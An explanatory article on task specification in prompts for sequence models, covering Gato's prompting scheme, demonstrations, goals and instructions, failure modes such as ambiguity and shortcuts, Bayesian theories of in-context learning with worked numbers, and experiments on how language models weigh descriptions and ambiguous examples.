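# How task specification in prompts fails: demonstrations, goals and instructions in sequence models

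## How does a prompt tell a sequence model what to do?

A prompt is the part of a model's input that specifies the task. A robot arm above a table with a red, a green and a blue block could stack red on blue, stack blue on green, or push the green block out of the way. The camera image is the same whichever of these its owner wants, so the image alone can't specify the task. One solution is to train a separate controller for every task. Another is to train a single model on many tasks and specify the wanted one in its input, as a written instruction, a picture of the result or a recording of the task being done. When prompting works, it takes much less work than training separate controllers, because the model doesn't have to be retrained.

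How much a prompt matters depends on whether the scene leaves the task open. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated robot tasks, includes ten that have the same objects in the same places and differ only in the goal. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small robot controller with and without the written instruction. On those ten tasks, it succeeded in 95.8% of attempts with the instruction and 9.2% without, which is about what it would get by picking one of the ten at random. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark where each scene belongs to a single task, removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 points.

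A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next element of a sequence. These elements, called tokens, can be pieces of words, patches of an image or single action values. Training adjusts the model's weights so that, given the beginning of a sequence, it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. In use, the model produces a token, adds it to the input and predicts again. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once.

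A policy is a model or rule that chooses actions from what it observes. A model trained to predict the next token in recordings of behaviour can serve as a policy, because if it can predict what a skilled operator did next, it can act by carrying out its own predictions. Researchers call this imitation, or behavioural cloning. Liu and colleagues write a policy for many tasks as π(· | s; T), a distribution over actions given what the robot has sensed so far, s, and the task, T. A prompt takes the place of T. In-context learning means changing what a model does through its prompt, without changing its weights. The literature on in-context learning for robots is young. In *In-Context Learning for Robots*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 412 works on or related to the method, 297 of which first appeared in 2024 or later.

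### Gato: one sequence for images, joints and actions

Gato was an early large attempt to use one prompted model for many kinds of task. Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained the 1.2-billion-parameter network on 604 tasks (*A Generalist Agent*, 2022). The same weights play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

To make that possible, the designers turned every kind of data into one flat row of tokens. Text becomes word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999. An image becomes squares of 16 by 16 pixels, taken in reading order, and a small image network converts each square into a vector. Button presses are whole numbers already. Joint angles vary continuously, so they first go through a formula that squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1:

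F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(100·256 + 1)

The logarithm gives small values more room. Readings between 0 and 1 take up about 45% of the positive half of the scale, even though that half covers readings up to 256. The designers then cut the range into 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins from 32,000 upwards so that they don't overlap with the numbers used for text. Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1, so they skip the formula.

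The row follows the order of events: the observation at one moment, a separator, the action, then the next observation. It gets long quickly. The block-stacking robot has two cameras of 128 by 128 pixels, which produce 128 image tokens per timestep before any joint readings are added. Based on the dataset sizes Reed and colleagues give, a timestep on the real robot takes roughly 156 tokens, and an episode has 400 timesteps.

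Training used the ordinary next-token objective with one restriction. The loss for a sequence of L tokens is

−Σ m(l) · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1}), summed over l = 1 to L,

where m(l) is 1 if token l is text or an action and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore learned to predict what the recorded agent did, but not what the camera would show afterwards. Most of the control data came from specialist agents, each trained on its own environment, and the designers kept the episodes that reached at least 80% of expert performance.

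Several tasks in the same environment can share a body, a camera format and a set of possible actions, so nothing described so far identifies the task. The usual fix would have been to give each task a numeric label, but Reed and colleagues used prompts instead, following language models. Labels exist only for the training tasks, whereas a prompt can contain a demonstration, which anyone can record for a new task. They hoped that Gato might eventually learn new tasks this way.

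They also had a subtler reason for starting with a demonstration. A sequence model treats its own past actions as evidence about what kind of sequence it is continuing. If the arm happens to drift towards the blue block, the movement resembles the start of a recording in which the task is to lift the blue block, so the model predicts actions that continue that task. The paper's term for this is self-delusion. A successful demonstration at the start should reduce it, because the task then no longer depends on the model's first few moves. This argument seems sound, but it is not a measured result.

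The model also had to learn to use prompts. In each training batch, 25% of the sequences began with a piece of another episode by the same source agent on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, where the result is visible in many environments, so they served as a goal. The other half came from anywhere in the episode. The remaining 75% of sequences had no prompt, so the model had to infer the task from the episode itself.

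In use, Gato receives the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, then the first observation of the real episode. It generates an action token by token, and software converts the tokens into a command. The environment responds, and the new observation is added to the sequence. DeepMind's web announcement, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), marks the prompt as optional, but Reed and colleagues used one by default in their control results. For the real robot arm, they cut the context length to 1 to keep up with 20 commands a second, so its stacking results are poor evidence about prompting.

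This procedure does not match the training, because half of the training prompts showed how an episode ends, while the prompt in use shows how one begins. In block stacking, 1,024 tokens cover between six and seven timesteps, or about a third of a second, and the arm hardly moves in that time. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, an average episode is about 5,000 tokens long, so the prompt covers a fifth of it. How informative a Gato prompt is therefore depends heavily on how many tokens the environment uses.

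Reed and colleagues used further training, rather than a prompt, to teach Gato a new stacking task. In every stacking episode in its original training data, a red block went on a blue one. To get it to put blue on green, they recorded 500 new demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and continued training the weights on them. The arm then succeeded in 60% of attempts.

### What each kind of prompt fixes and leaves open

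Gato's prompts were demonstrations and, in effect, goals. Most robot models since then take written instructions. The three differ in what they settle.

| Prompt | What it fixes | What it leaves open | With the three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One complete way of doing the task, with its objects, order and path | Which features matter and which are accidents of the recording | The arm puts red on blue, but red is also the block on the left |
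| Goal | The end state | The route, the order and the manner, and which parts of the picture count | A picture of red on blue, with green in one corner |
| Instruction | Whatever the words name | Whatever they do not name | "Put red on blue", with no word on where the tower should stand |

A demonstration carries the most information, but this helps only if the user needs it. Huang and colleagues give the example of a drawing, where a recording shows the order and direction of the strokes but the finished picture does not. They consider a goal image sufficient when only a visible end state matters. More information can also mislead. In a study of three laundry tasks that they discuss, language was more reliable than demonstrations, and in some of the failures with demonstrations, the model correctly carried out the wrong fold.

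A goal image specifies too much, because it fixes every pixel, including those that don't matter to the task. *RT-Sketch* (2024) therefore proposes using hand-drawn sketches as goals. A sketch can leave out irrelevant detail and still show where things go, which often takes many words to describe.

Knowing that a prompt is an instruction tells us very little about what it specifies. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026), on what people leave unsaid to robots, includes a request that yellow objects end up in the left bin and blue ones in the right. This is a goal prompt in words, and it specifies no actions. At the other extreme, a test instruction in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tells the robot to put an apple on a pan, and also to approach from overhead, line up the gripper with the apple and let go only above the centre. The paper tested this kind of wording on π0.5, a vision-language-action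 model (VLA), which is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Its performance fell when the wording was over-specified and also when it was under-specified.

### Four ways for the task to get lost

A prompt may fit more than one task, which is known as task ambiguity. Whether this matters depends on the user's preferences as well as the prompt's wording. In *CodeDiffuser* (2025), a robot hangs mugs on a stand with several branches. Some instructions name the mug but not the branch, and any free branch then counts as success. If the user had a particular branch in mind, the same instruction could lead the robot to choose the wrong one.

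A clear prompt can also have no effect. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made almost the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. The model had apparently learned a shortcut, a cue (here the look of the scene) that predicted the right action in training well enough for the model to neglect the words.

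Some prompts fail because they are too long for the model's context window. If a demonstration needs 60,000 tokens and the window holds 1,024, the part that would identify the task may never reach the model, and prompting gave Gato no significant gain in early tests on new environments. The user has still specified the task correctly, and a model with the same training and a larger window might have followed the prompt.

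A model can also lose its prompt partway through a task. Gato's default prompt fills the whole context window, so new observations push out the start of the demonstration. Its designers added a memory mechanism that carries some earlier computation forward. Language-model agents on long jobs face a similar problem with compaction, in which software replaces their earlier context with a shorter summary. If the summary omits an instruction, that instruction no longer constrains the agent.

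Pursuing the wrong task is different from failing to carry out the right one. The usual score, the success rate, is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task, so it doesn't distinguish between the two failures. *FIT-MAC* (2026) shows an example of each. One robot, told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, takes the bowl next to the ramekin. Another identifies the correct bowl but repeatedly fails to grip it.

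Clumsy movement seems to account for a large share of robot failures. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any moment and, separately, whether the task succeeded. A fine-tuned version of π0, another VLA, came close to the correct object in 84.5% of trials but completed the task in only 30.4%. The first measure is generous, since a gripper can pass near an object by chance and the measure ignores where the object is supposed to go.

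The *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI Technical Team, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with and without the arm. The model succeeded in 22.5% of attempts when it had to control the arm through the benchmark's standard interface, and in 76.2% when a special command moved the objects along a path the model chose. It ran at a higher reasoning effort in the version without the arm, so the arm may not explain the whole gap, but it very likely explains most of it.

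Finding the correct task in a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses that information well. One of the policies that Chen and colleagues built succeeded in only 37% of attempts on the ten shared-scene tasks, although a small classifier could read the correct task from its internal state every time. They conclude that the policy had identified the task but lacked the visual detail to perform it. That may well be right, but the part of the network that generates the actions could instead have made poor use of the task information.

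Testing behaviour avoids this difficulty. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping the scene fixed and changing only the demonstration. If a robot packs kits of parts and the new recording shows three parts instead of two, the robot should select three, even if it grips them badly. A recording of a different person packing the same number should not change its choice.

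## How does a model work out the task from examples and descriptions?

When a robot selects three parts because the new recording shows three, the model has worked out a task from the recording. The best-developed explanation of how it does this uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. On this account, training leaves the model with a range of tasks that a prompt might call for and a probability for each. The prompt raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions that fit each task, weighted by how probable the task is.

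Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this account of language models into one formula:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A concept is a hidden property of a text that governs what tends to follow what, and here it plays the part of the task. The term p(concept | prompt) is the probability of a concept once the model has read the prompt, which statisticians call the posterior. The term p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability the output would have if that concept were certainly the right one. The integral adds up the products over all concepts. Bayes' rule supplies the posterior:

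p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) · p(concept)

Here p(concept) is the prior, the probability of the concept before the model reads the prompt. The likelihood, p(prompt | concept), is how probable the prompt would be if the concept were right. The sign ∝ means the products need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose that a prompt lists pairs of verbs and that only two tasks are possible: "copy the verb", with a prior of 0.8, and "give its past tense", with a prior of 0.2. The pair put/put is equally likely under both tasks, so it doesn't change these probabilities, and neither would a hundred more pairs like cut/cut. The next pair is walk/walked. Allowing for occasional slips, we give it a probability of 0.02 under copying and 0.98 under past tense. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for copying and 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 for past tense, so the probability of past tense rises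 to 0.196 / 0.212, or about 0.925. If the next verb is "jump", the probability of the answer "jumped" is 0.925 × 0.98 + 0.075 × 0.02, or about 0.91. Without walk/walked, it would have been 0.21.

A prompt is ambiguous when it is about equally likely under two tasks, and more examples help only if they tell the tasks apart. If the red block is on the left in every recording, even a hundred recordings won't change the relative probability of "move the red block" and "move the left-hand block", so the model's choice depends on its prior. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give a similar case in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. Japan/Tokyo and France/Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", but Australia/Sydney and Turkey/Istanbul fit only "largest city".

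### Why predicting text might lead to inferring tasks

Xie and colleagues argue that a language model learns to infer tasks during ordinary training, without being explicitly trained to do so, because this helps it predict long documents. For example, a short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that has recognised the text as a biography can better predict what comes next.

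In their mathematical version, every training document starts with a randomly drawn concept. The concept sets the probabilities in a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The true probability of the next token in such a document is exactly the average in the formula above, so a network that fits the training data perfectly must give the same answers as Bayesian inference, whatever it computes internally.

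A prompt made of examples doesn't look like one of these documents. "Albert Einstein was German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" jumps from a nationality to a new name, where a biography would go on to an occupation. Such jumps are improbable under the right concept too, and they could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the examples win out if, for every rival concept θ,

Σ KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, summed over the tokens j = 1 to k of one example,

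where θ* is the concept behind the prompt. KL_j measures how strongly, on average, the j-th token of an example favours θ* over θ. The two ε terms limit how much the start of an example and the separator before it can mislead. When the condition holds, the probability of every rival shrinks exponentially relative to θ* as the number of examples grows. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because the input words carry evidence about the task as well as the answers.

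To check the theory, they generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and an older type of network on this text. Both answered more accurately when the prompts contained more and longer examples. In further tests with a small Transformer, in-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, and also when the prompt's concept was missing from the training data. The second failure follows from the formula, because a task with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero, whatever the prompt contains. This may also partly explain why Gato's designers used further training for a new stacking task, since every stacking episode in the original data put red on blue.

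The theorem covers fewer cases than the idea it supports. It assumes that text comes from hidden Markov models, that the network fits that text perfectly and that the network has learned the right concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that nobody has used this approach to show that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference.

### How many demonstrations is a description worth?

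Xie and colleagues' prompts consist of examples, but in practice most prompts describe the task in words. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the account to descriptions by treating them as priors. The paper defines a description's specificity as how little it leaves open if it is about the right task, and its reliability as the probability that it is about the right task. An instruction can be about the wrong task because it is out of date or was meant for something else.

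They worked out the consequences for linear regression, where both properties are plain numbers. An everyday example is a shop that sells five kinds of goods. Each receipt shows how many of each kind a customer bought and the approximate total, but not the unit prices. The task is to predict the total for a new basket. The receipts are demonstrations, and a price list would be a description.

The task is a list w of d hidden numbers (the prices). A demonstration consists of d inputs x and an output y = w·x + noise. The inputs and the noise are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Without a description, each entry of w follows a normal distribution around 0 with variance τ₀². A relevant description gives a list m whose entries are each within about τ of the corresponding entry of w. Its specificity is c = 1/τ², so c = 100 means each listed price is accurate to about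 0.1. A slightly outdated price list is relevant but less specific. An irrelevant description is a price list from a different shop, whose numbers are unrelated to w.

To compare descriptions with demonstrations, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a measure from Bayesian statistics, effective sample size. Let R_desc(n) be the expected squared error of a predictor that has the description and n demonstrations, and R_base(t) its error with t demonstrations and no description. Find the smallest t at which the two errors are equal:

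R_base(t) = R_desc(n), and then ESS_n = t − n

If a model predicts as accurately from the price list and ten receipts as from thirty receipts alone, the list is worth twenty receipts. This definition of a description's worth requires only the model's prediction errors, so it also applies to a language model whose prior nobody can inspect directly.

Take a fully reliable description and no demonstrations. Each of the d prices has an expected squared error of τ², so the total error is d/c. A predictor with t demonstrations, no description and hardly any prior knowledge has an error of d/(t − d − 1). Setting the two equal gives

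t = c + d + 1

The extra d + 1 comes from the randomness of the inputs. Some combinations of goods rarely appear on receipts, so some price differences are harder to estimate than others. If every receipt were equally informative about every price, the error would be d/t and the description would be worth exactly c demonstrations. For d = 5 and c = 100, the formula gives 106 demonstrations, and the same description is still worth 103 to a predictor that already has 100.

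This value depends on the description being complete. If the list gives precise prices for only four of the five goods, with c = 100 and τ₀² = 10, its value falls from about 106 demonstrations to 4.6, because the missing price causes nearly all of the error. Demonstrations can supply the missing information, and after 100 of them, the four-price list is worth another 68.5 demonstrations. An instruction that is exact about everything it mentions can still be worth only a few examples if it omits something that affects the result.

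A description may be worth a fixed number of demonstrations and still matter less to the prediction as demonstrations are added, because it makes up a smaller share of the evidence. How fast its influence fades depends on the set of possible tasks. Tong and colleagues assumed a finite list of tasks and proved that the instruction's influence generally has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The exception is a prompt that attaches different wrong instructions to different demonstrations. In the regression model, where tasks vary continuously, a description worth c demonstrations has a share of roughly c/(c + n) in the prediction after n demonstrations, so a description with c = 100 still counts for about half after 100 demonstrations.

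### When the description may be wrong

If the description has reliability p, the prior is a mixture that gives weight p to the description's prior and weight 1 − p to the prior without the description. Before any demonstrations, there is no evidence about which part applies, so the best guess for the prices is p·m, the list scaled down towards zero.

Suppose p = 0.9 and the list is perfectly precise, with squared errors measured as a share of the original variance τ₀². When the list is from the right shop, the guess falls short by a tenth, so the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. When the list is from another shop, the average squared error is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.81 = 0.19, and the general formula is 1 − p². Even a perfectly precise list therefore leaves 19% of the original variance, almost all of it from the one case in ten where the list is from another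 shop.

Demonstrations alone soon do as well. When the prior is very broad, each of the first d demonstrations settles one of the d unknown directions, so t of them leave a share 1 − t/d of the error. This equals 1 − p² when

t = p²d

which is 4.05 for p = 0.9 and d = 5. With the somewhat narrower prior in the numerical examples (τ₀² = 10), the ceiling is about 4.7. Raising the specificity from 1 to 100 increases the value of a fully reliable description from 5.9 demonstrations to 106, but that of a 90% reliable one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

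The receipts change this, because they show whether the list fits. The 90% reliable description with c = 100 is worth 4.6 demonstrations after the model has seen three, 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after a hundred. A fully reliable but very vague description, with c of about 0.52, is also worth 4.7 at the start, but only 0.45 after a hundred demonstrations. Vagueness and unreliability therefore lower a description's value equally when it stands alone, but examples can make up only for the unreliability. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction that may be wrong should come with demonstrations. For a user who can do either, this seems better than making the instruction longer.

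### How closely do trained models match these figures?

All the numbers so far come from an ideal Bayesian predictor. Nguyen and colleagues first compared it with small Transformers trained from scratch on the regression problem. They trained each network on descriptions of a single specificity and reliability. Its input contained the list m but neither c nor p, so it had to learn both during training. On prompts like those in training, with no demonstrations, the networks came close to the ideal. The largest gap at d = 5 was 14.3 demonstrations against 16.1, for fully reliable descriptions with c = 10.

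The networks did less well when the reliability of the descriptions changed after training. Those trained on 90% reliable descriptions gave the description a weight of about 0.88 even when every test description was right, and got only 60% of the value they could have got from it. Networks trained on descriptions that were always right relied on them too much. When one test description in ten was wrong, their predictions were worse with the description than without it once the prompt contained six or more demonstrations. They behaved as if the description had to be relevant, even when the demonstrations contradicted it. Networks avoided this harm when 1% of their training descriptions were irrelevant. Gato's training prompts always came from the right task, so nothing in its training would have taught it to discount a prompt from the wrong task.

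Nguyen and colleagues stated the specificity in the prompt for language models, because these models had not trained on this problem. The task was to predict the next number in a series. A prompt might list 548 and 431, give the standard deviation of the series as 60, and describe the unknown mean as a random draw from a normal distribution centred on 510, with a standard deviation of 30. This description is as informative as four demonstrations, since 60²/30² = 4. The Bayesian prediction is (c·m + n·ȳ)/(c + n), where c is 4, m is 510, and ȳ is the average of the n numbers shown. In this example, the prediction is about 503.

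They ran six models on 200 such tasks, and tested five of the models both with and without reasoning, which is text a model generates before it answers. The table shows the median value of a very specific description (c = 36) across prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. In the last two columns, one description in ten was wrong, and the prompt stated this risk.

| Predictor | Reliable, no reasoning | Reliable, reasoning | 90% reliable, no reasoning | 90% reliable, reasoning |
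|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reference | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not run | 28 | not run | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | not run | not run |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | not run | not run |

Without reasoning, every model relied far too little on the description, even though the prompt stated how precise it was. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus, Gemma and Qwen predicted almost as accurately as the reference. Despite this accuracy, Qwen's score is undefined, because no number of demonstrations without a description brought its error as low as its error with one. The score for gpt-oss-20b is undefined for the same reason, but this model also made arithmetic mistakes.

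Specific descriptions are also accurate, so a model could score well by trusting every description. To rule this out, Nguyen and colleagues gave the same descriptions but stated their specificity as 4 instead of 36. The reference's score fell from 34.6 to 13.7, and the scores of GPT-6 Sol, Opus and Gemma with reasoning fell to between 11 and 14. These models were evidently using the stated specificity.

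With descriptions that are 90% reliable, nearly all of the value comes from noticing when the demonstrations contradict the description. A predictor that kept its trust in the description at 0.9 would score only 0.3. GPT-6 Sol and Opus matched the reference when they used reasoning, so they must have adjusted their trust to the evidence.

They did this only when the prompt specified the alternative. In that experiment, the prompt included a warning that if the description was wrong, the mean could be any whole number from 100 to 999. Another version gave the description a 50% chance of being wrong and described the mean in that case only as "unknown". With this version, GPT-6 Sol kept its trust in the description at one half in 89% of replies, and Opus did so in 80%, regardless of the numbers. When the prompt specified the alternative, 90% of GPT-6 Sol's replies and 98% of Opus's agreed with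 the reference. The vaguer prompt has no single correct answer, because one can't judge how badly a description fits without something to compare it with. But everyday instructions hardly ever state what the task would be if the instruction were wrong, so the vaguer prompt is more realistic.

Another experiment replaced the numbers with words. The models had to sort messages into two folders under one of 60 possible rules, each based on two properties, such as whether the message requests a payment. A specific note narrowed the possible rules to two. Given alongside two sorted messages, the note helped an ideal predictor as much as 11.4 more sorted messages would have. The figure was 9.9 for Haiku and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. A high figure doesn't guarantee good predictions, however. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning scored 13.5 despite much larger errors, because it learned so slowly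 from sorted messages that it needed many of them to match any other help.

Looser wording weakened the agreement. When the prompt gave the mean as "about" some value, "give or take" some amount, Haiku repeated the stated value in 71% of the replies that included reasoning. That isn't clearly a mistake, since "give or take 30" doesn't define a probability distribution. Still, it suggests that the good results depend on prompts that state the statistics explicitly.

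The theory also simplifies instructions. A description in the regression model points to a single task and is either relevant or irrelevant as a whole. Real instructions may list several acceptable outcomes, or name the right object but the wrong place. Nguyen and colleagues suggest how to extend the model to both cases, but the calculations above include neither.

### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

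*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) argues that it is not. The argument concerns data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips or patients in a trial. If a Bayesian predictor treats the data as unordered, shuffling the data can't change its predictions. Adding its own guesses to the data can't change its predictions on average either. Suppose it has seen 50 flips, invents the 51st and then predicts the 52nd. Averaged over the possible values of the invented flip, its prediction for the 52nd must equal its original prediction for the 51st, because an invented flip carries no information. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

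Falck and colleagues gave language models such as Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of outcomes and had them continue it many times. After 50 coin flips, most models' predictions did not drift on average over 25 further flips, but drift was more common over 100. With draws from a normal distribution, the predictions of every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted over 50 further draws. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank too slowly as the data grew.

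The drift over 100 flips is the weaker evidence, because small errors accumulate. Falck and colleagues' analysis implies that a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so somewhere in 100 steps. The result for normal draws is harder to explain away, but it refutes only the claim that these models treat unordered data as unordered. Xie and colleagues' ideal predictor treats a prompt as one continuous document, in which order can matter, so its predictions could change with the order of the examples and still follow Bayes' rule exactly. That sensitivity is still a problem for a user who supplies examples in arbitrary order and wants the same task inferred every time. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

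Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian on unordered data, and measure how many more bits the models need than a Bayesian predictor to encode the next symbol. After 256 symbols, two Qwen2.5 models needed only 0.011 to 0.020 extra bits for two-valued data and 0.022 to 0.039 for four-valued data.

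These gaps are small, but after 256 coin flips, counting heads gives almost the same prediction as Bayes' rule, so the test hardly distinguishes between the two. In Chlon and colleagues' comparison on short prompts, which is a better test, the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple counts, which give a probability of zero to anything that has not yet appeared. On a harder task, continuing pairs of numbers, the gap was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. On this evidence, the models approximate Bayesian prediction on simple data, but they do so least well when examples are few, which is when a prompt is most likely to be ambiguous.

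Newer models do better when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had language models update probabilities over invented classes of protein, so that the models couldn't rely on remembered facts. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, modern models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula existed. When there was no formula, they closely approximated the probabilities if they could run code.

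This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' results, but it gives little support to Xie and colleagues' theory that inference happens implicitly, as a by-product of predicting the next token. A model that writes out a page of working and applies Bayes' rule to stated numbers is making the inference explicitly. The same models fell well short when they answered directly.

A policy that outputs actions directly, as Gato does, doesn't write out intermediate steps. The closest evidence about such a policy comes from the small Transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained, which also answered without writing out steps. They came close to the Bayesian ideal, but this was on the kind of problem, and at the level of reliability, that they had seen in training. This is consistent with the research collected in *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which shows that the rule a Transformer applies to regression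 examples changes with the diversity of its training tasks, and that its predictions can differ from the Bayesian ones on families of functions it has not seen before.

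## What do language models do when examples fit more than one task?

Suppose a prompt contains a single example, with the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words that contain the letter T or the words with three letters. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Instruction Induction* to illustrate ambiguity. A second example can show which task is meant. For the input "The dog sat quietly", listing the words that contain T gives "The, sat, quietly", while listing the three-letter words gives "The, dog, sat".

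Honovich and colleagues showed people five examples of each of 24 simple tasks and asked them to describe the task. In all but one task, at least four out of five people wrote a correct description. Models sometimes gave a rule that was nearly right. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, described the task of forming plurals as "Add 's' to the end of each word", which fits cat/cats but not box/boxes.

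### People and models on AmbiBench

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test in which every sentence has two features that could determine its label. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labeled Y. X could mean that the sentence mentions a person or that it mentions an indoor place. The label of "The researcher is in the meadow" would show which, because that sentence mentions a person but no indoor place. AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs. The other two pairs combine a religious leader with the gender of a pronoun, and a proper noun with a negation.

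In the first experiment, people and models saw an instruction and two labelled sentences that fit more than one task. The instruction either named the intended feature or left it out. When it named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, and the other models did much worse. When the instruction left the feature out, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. On the negation task, however, people still scored 100%, apparently because a "not" stands out to them. The same tendency would have misled them if the intended feature had been the proper noun.

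The second experiment tested learning from examples, with up to 20 labelled sentences shown one at a time. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of distinguishing the two tasks. After five sentences, the chance that both tasks still fit is one in 16, and an ideal learner would get about 97% of the next answers right. All the models and the people fell well short of this. The people also did clearly worse than text-davinci-002, although some of them may have been tired or distracted by the end.

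Size alone didn't explain that model's success. The original davinci, a very large model without training on human feedback, did worse than a smaller model called curie. Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data happened to include ambiguous instructions accompanied by examples. To test this, they trained davinci further on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two, whose features were new to it. Davinci then caught up with text-davinci-002, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied didn't improve its performance.

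This suggests that a model can learn a general skill of using examples to tell tasks apart, but only from training data that require it. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues' small networks learned to discount wrong descriptions only if their training had included some.

The AmbiBench scores come from 2022 models, which are several generations old. The nearest equivalent with current models is Nguyen and colleagues' message-sorting experiment, but it measured how much a note about the rule helped, so it doesn't show which rule a model defaults to when the examples fit two.

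### Which reading do models prefer?

On the Bayesian account, a model's choice between two rules that fit equally well reveals its prior. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured such preferences in the original davinci and in text-davinci-002. Each prompt contained 16 texts labelled 0 or 1, and two features matched the labels perfectly. For instance, every text labelled 1 might be a positive film review and every text labelled 0 a negative restaurant review. The models then labelled texts on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

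Both models strongly preferred sentiment to most of the alternatives, such as a review's length. They showed no clear preference between the toxicity of a comment and other features, such as the religion it mentioned. They differed on pairs of sentences, where the usual task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. When the labels also matched the kind of source, such as government documents or fiction, davinci followed the source in almost 90% of cases. text-davinci-002 did so in 29% of cases when the sources were government documents and fiction, and in 40% when they were government documents and telephone calls. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a preference in numerical tasks too, where GPT-3 favoured increasing functions, though examples could shift this.

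Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature. They used labels that named the feature (such as "short" and "long"), an instruction, or a short explanation after each example. They also tried replacing half of the 16 examples with decisive ones, for which only the intended feature gave the right label. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature on the sentence pairs.

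| Prompt | Source (government or fiction) | Length of the second sentence | Word overlap between the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ambiguous examples | 28.7% | 27.3% | 39.2% |
| With labels that name the feature | 95.5% | 22.8% | 36.0% |
| With an instruction | 70.7% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| With explanations | 76.4% | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| With eight decisive examples | 66.0% | 40.1% | 51.9% |

Naming the source in the labels worked better than giving eight decisive examples. For length and word overlap, no method got the model much above 50%. A strong prior is unlikely to explain this by itself, because under Bayes' rule eight decisive examples would outweigh any prior that wasn't extreme, unless the predictor expected many of the labels to be wrong. The model seems to have made poor use of the evidence. Instructions helped the original davinci even less. They raised its average score by 1.6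 points when the intended feature was the usual one and lowered it by 2.4 points when it was not.

Current models follow instructions far better, so these percentages are a poor guide to how they behave. But the comparison shows that an example can logically settle which task is intended and still not change what a model does.

### Why wrong labels often did little harm

An earlier experiment raised doubts about how much models learn from the pairing of inputs and labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples each of familiar tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions. They then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores generally fell by no more than 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

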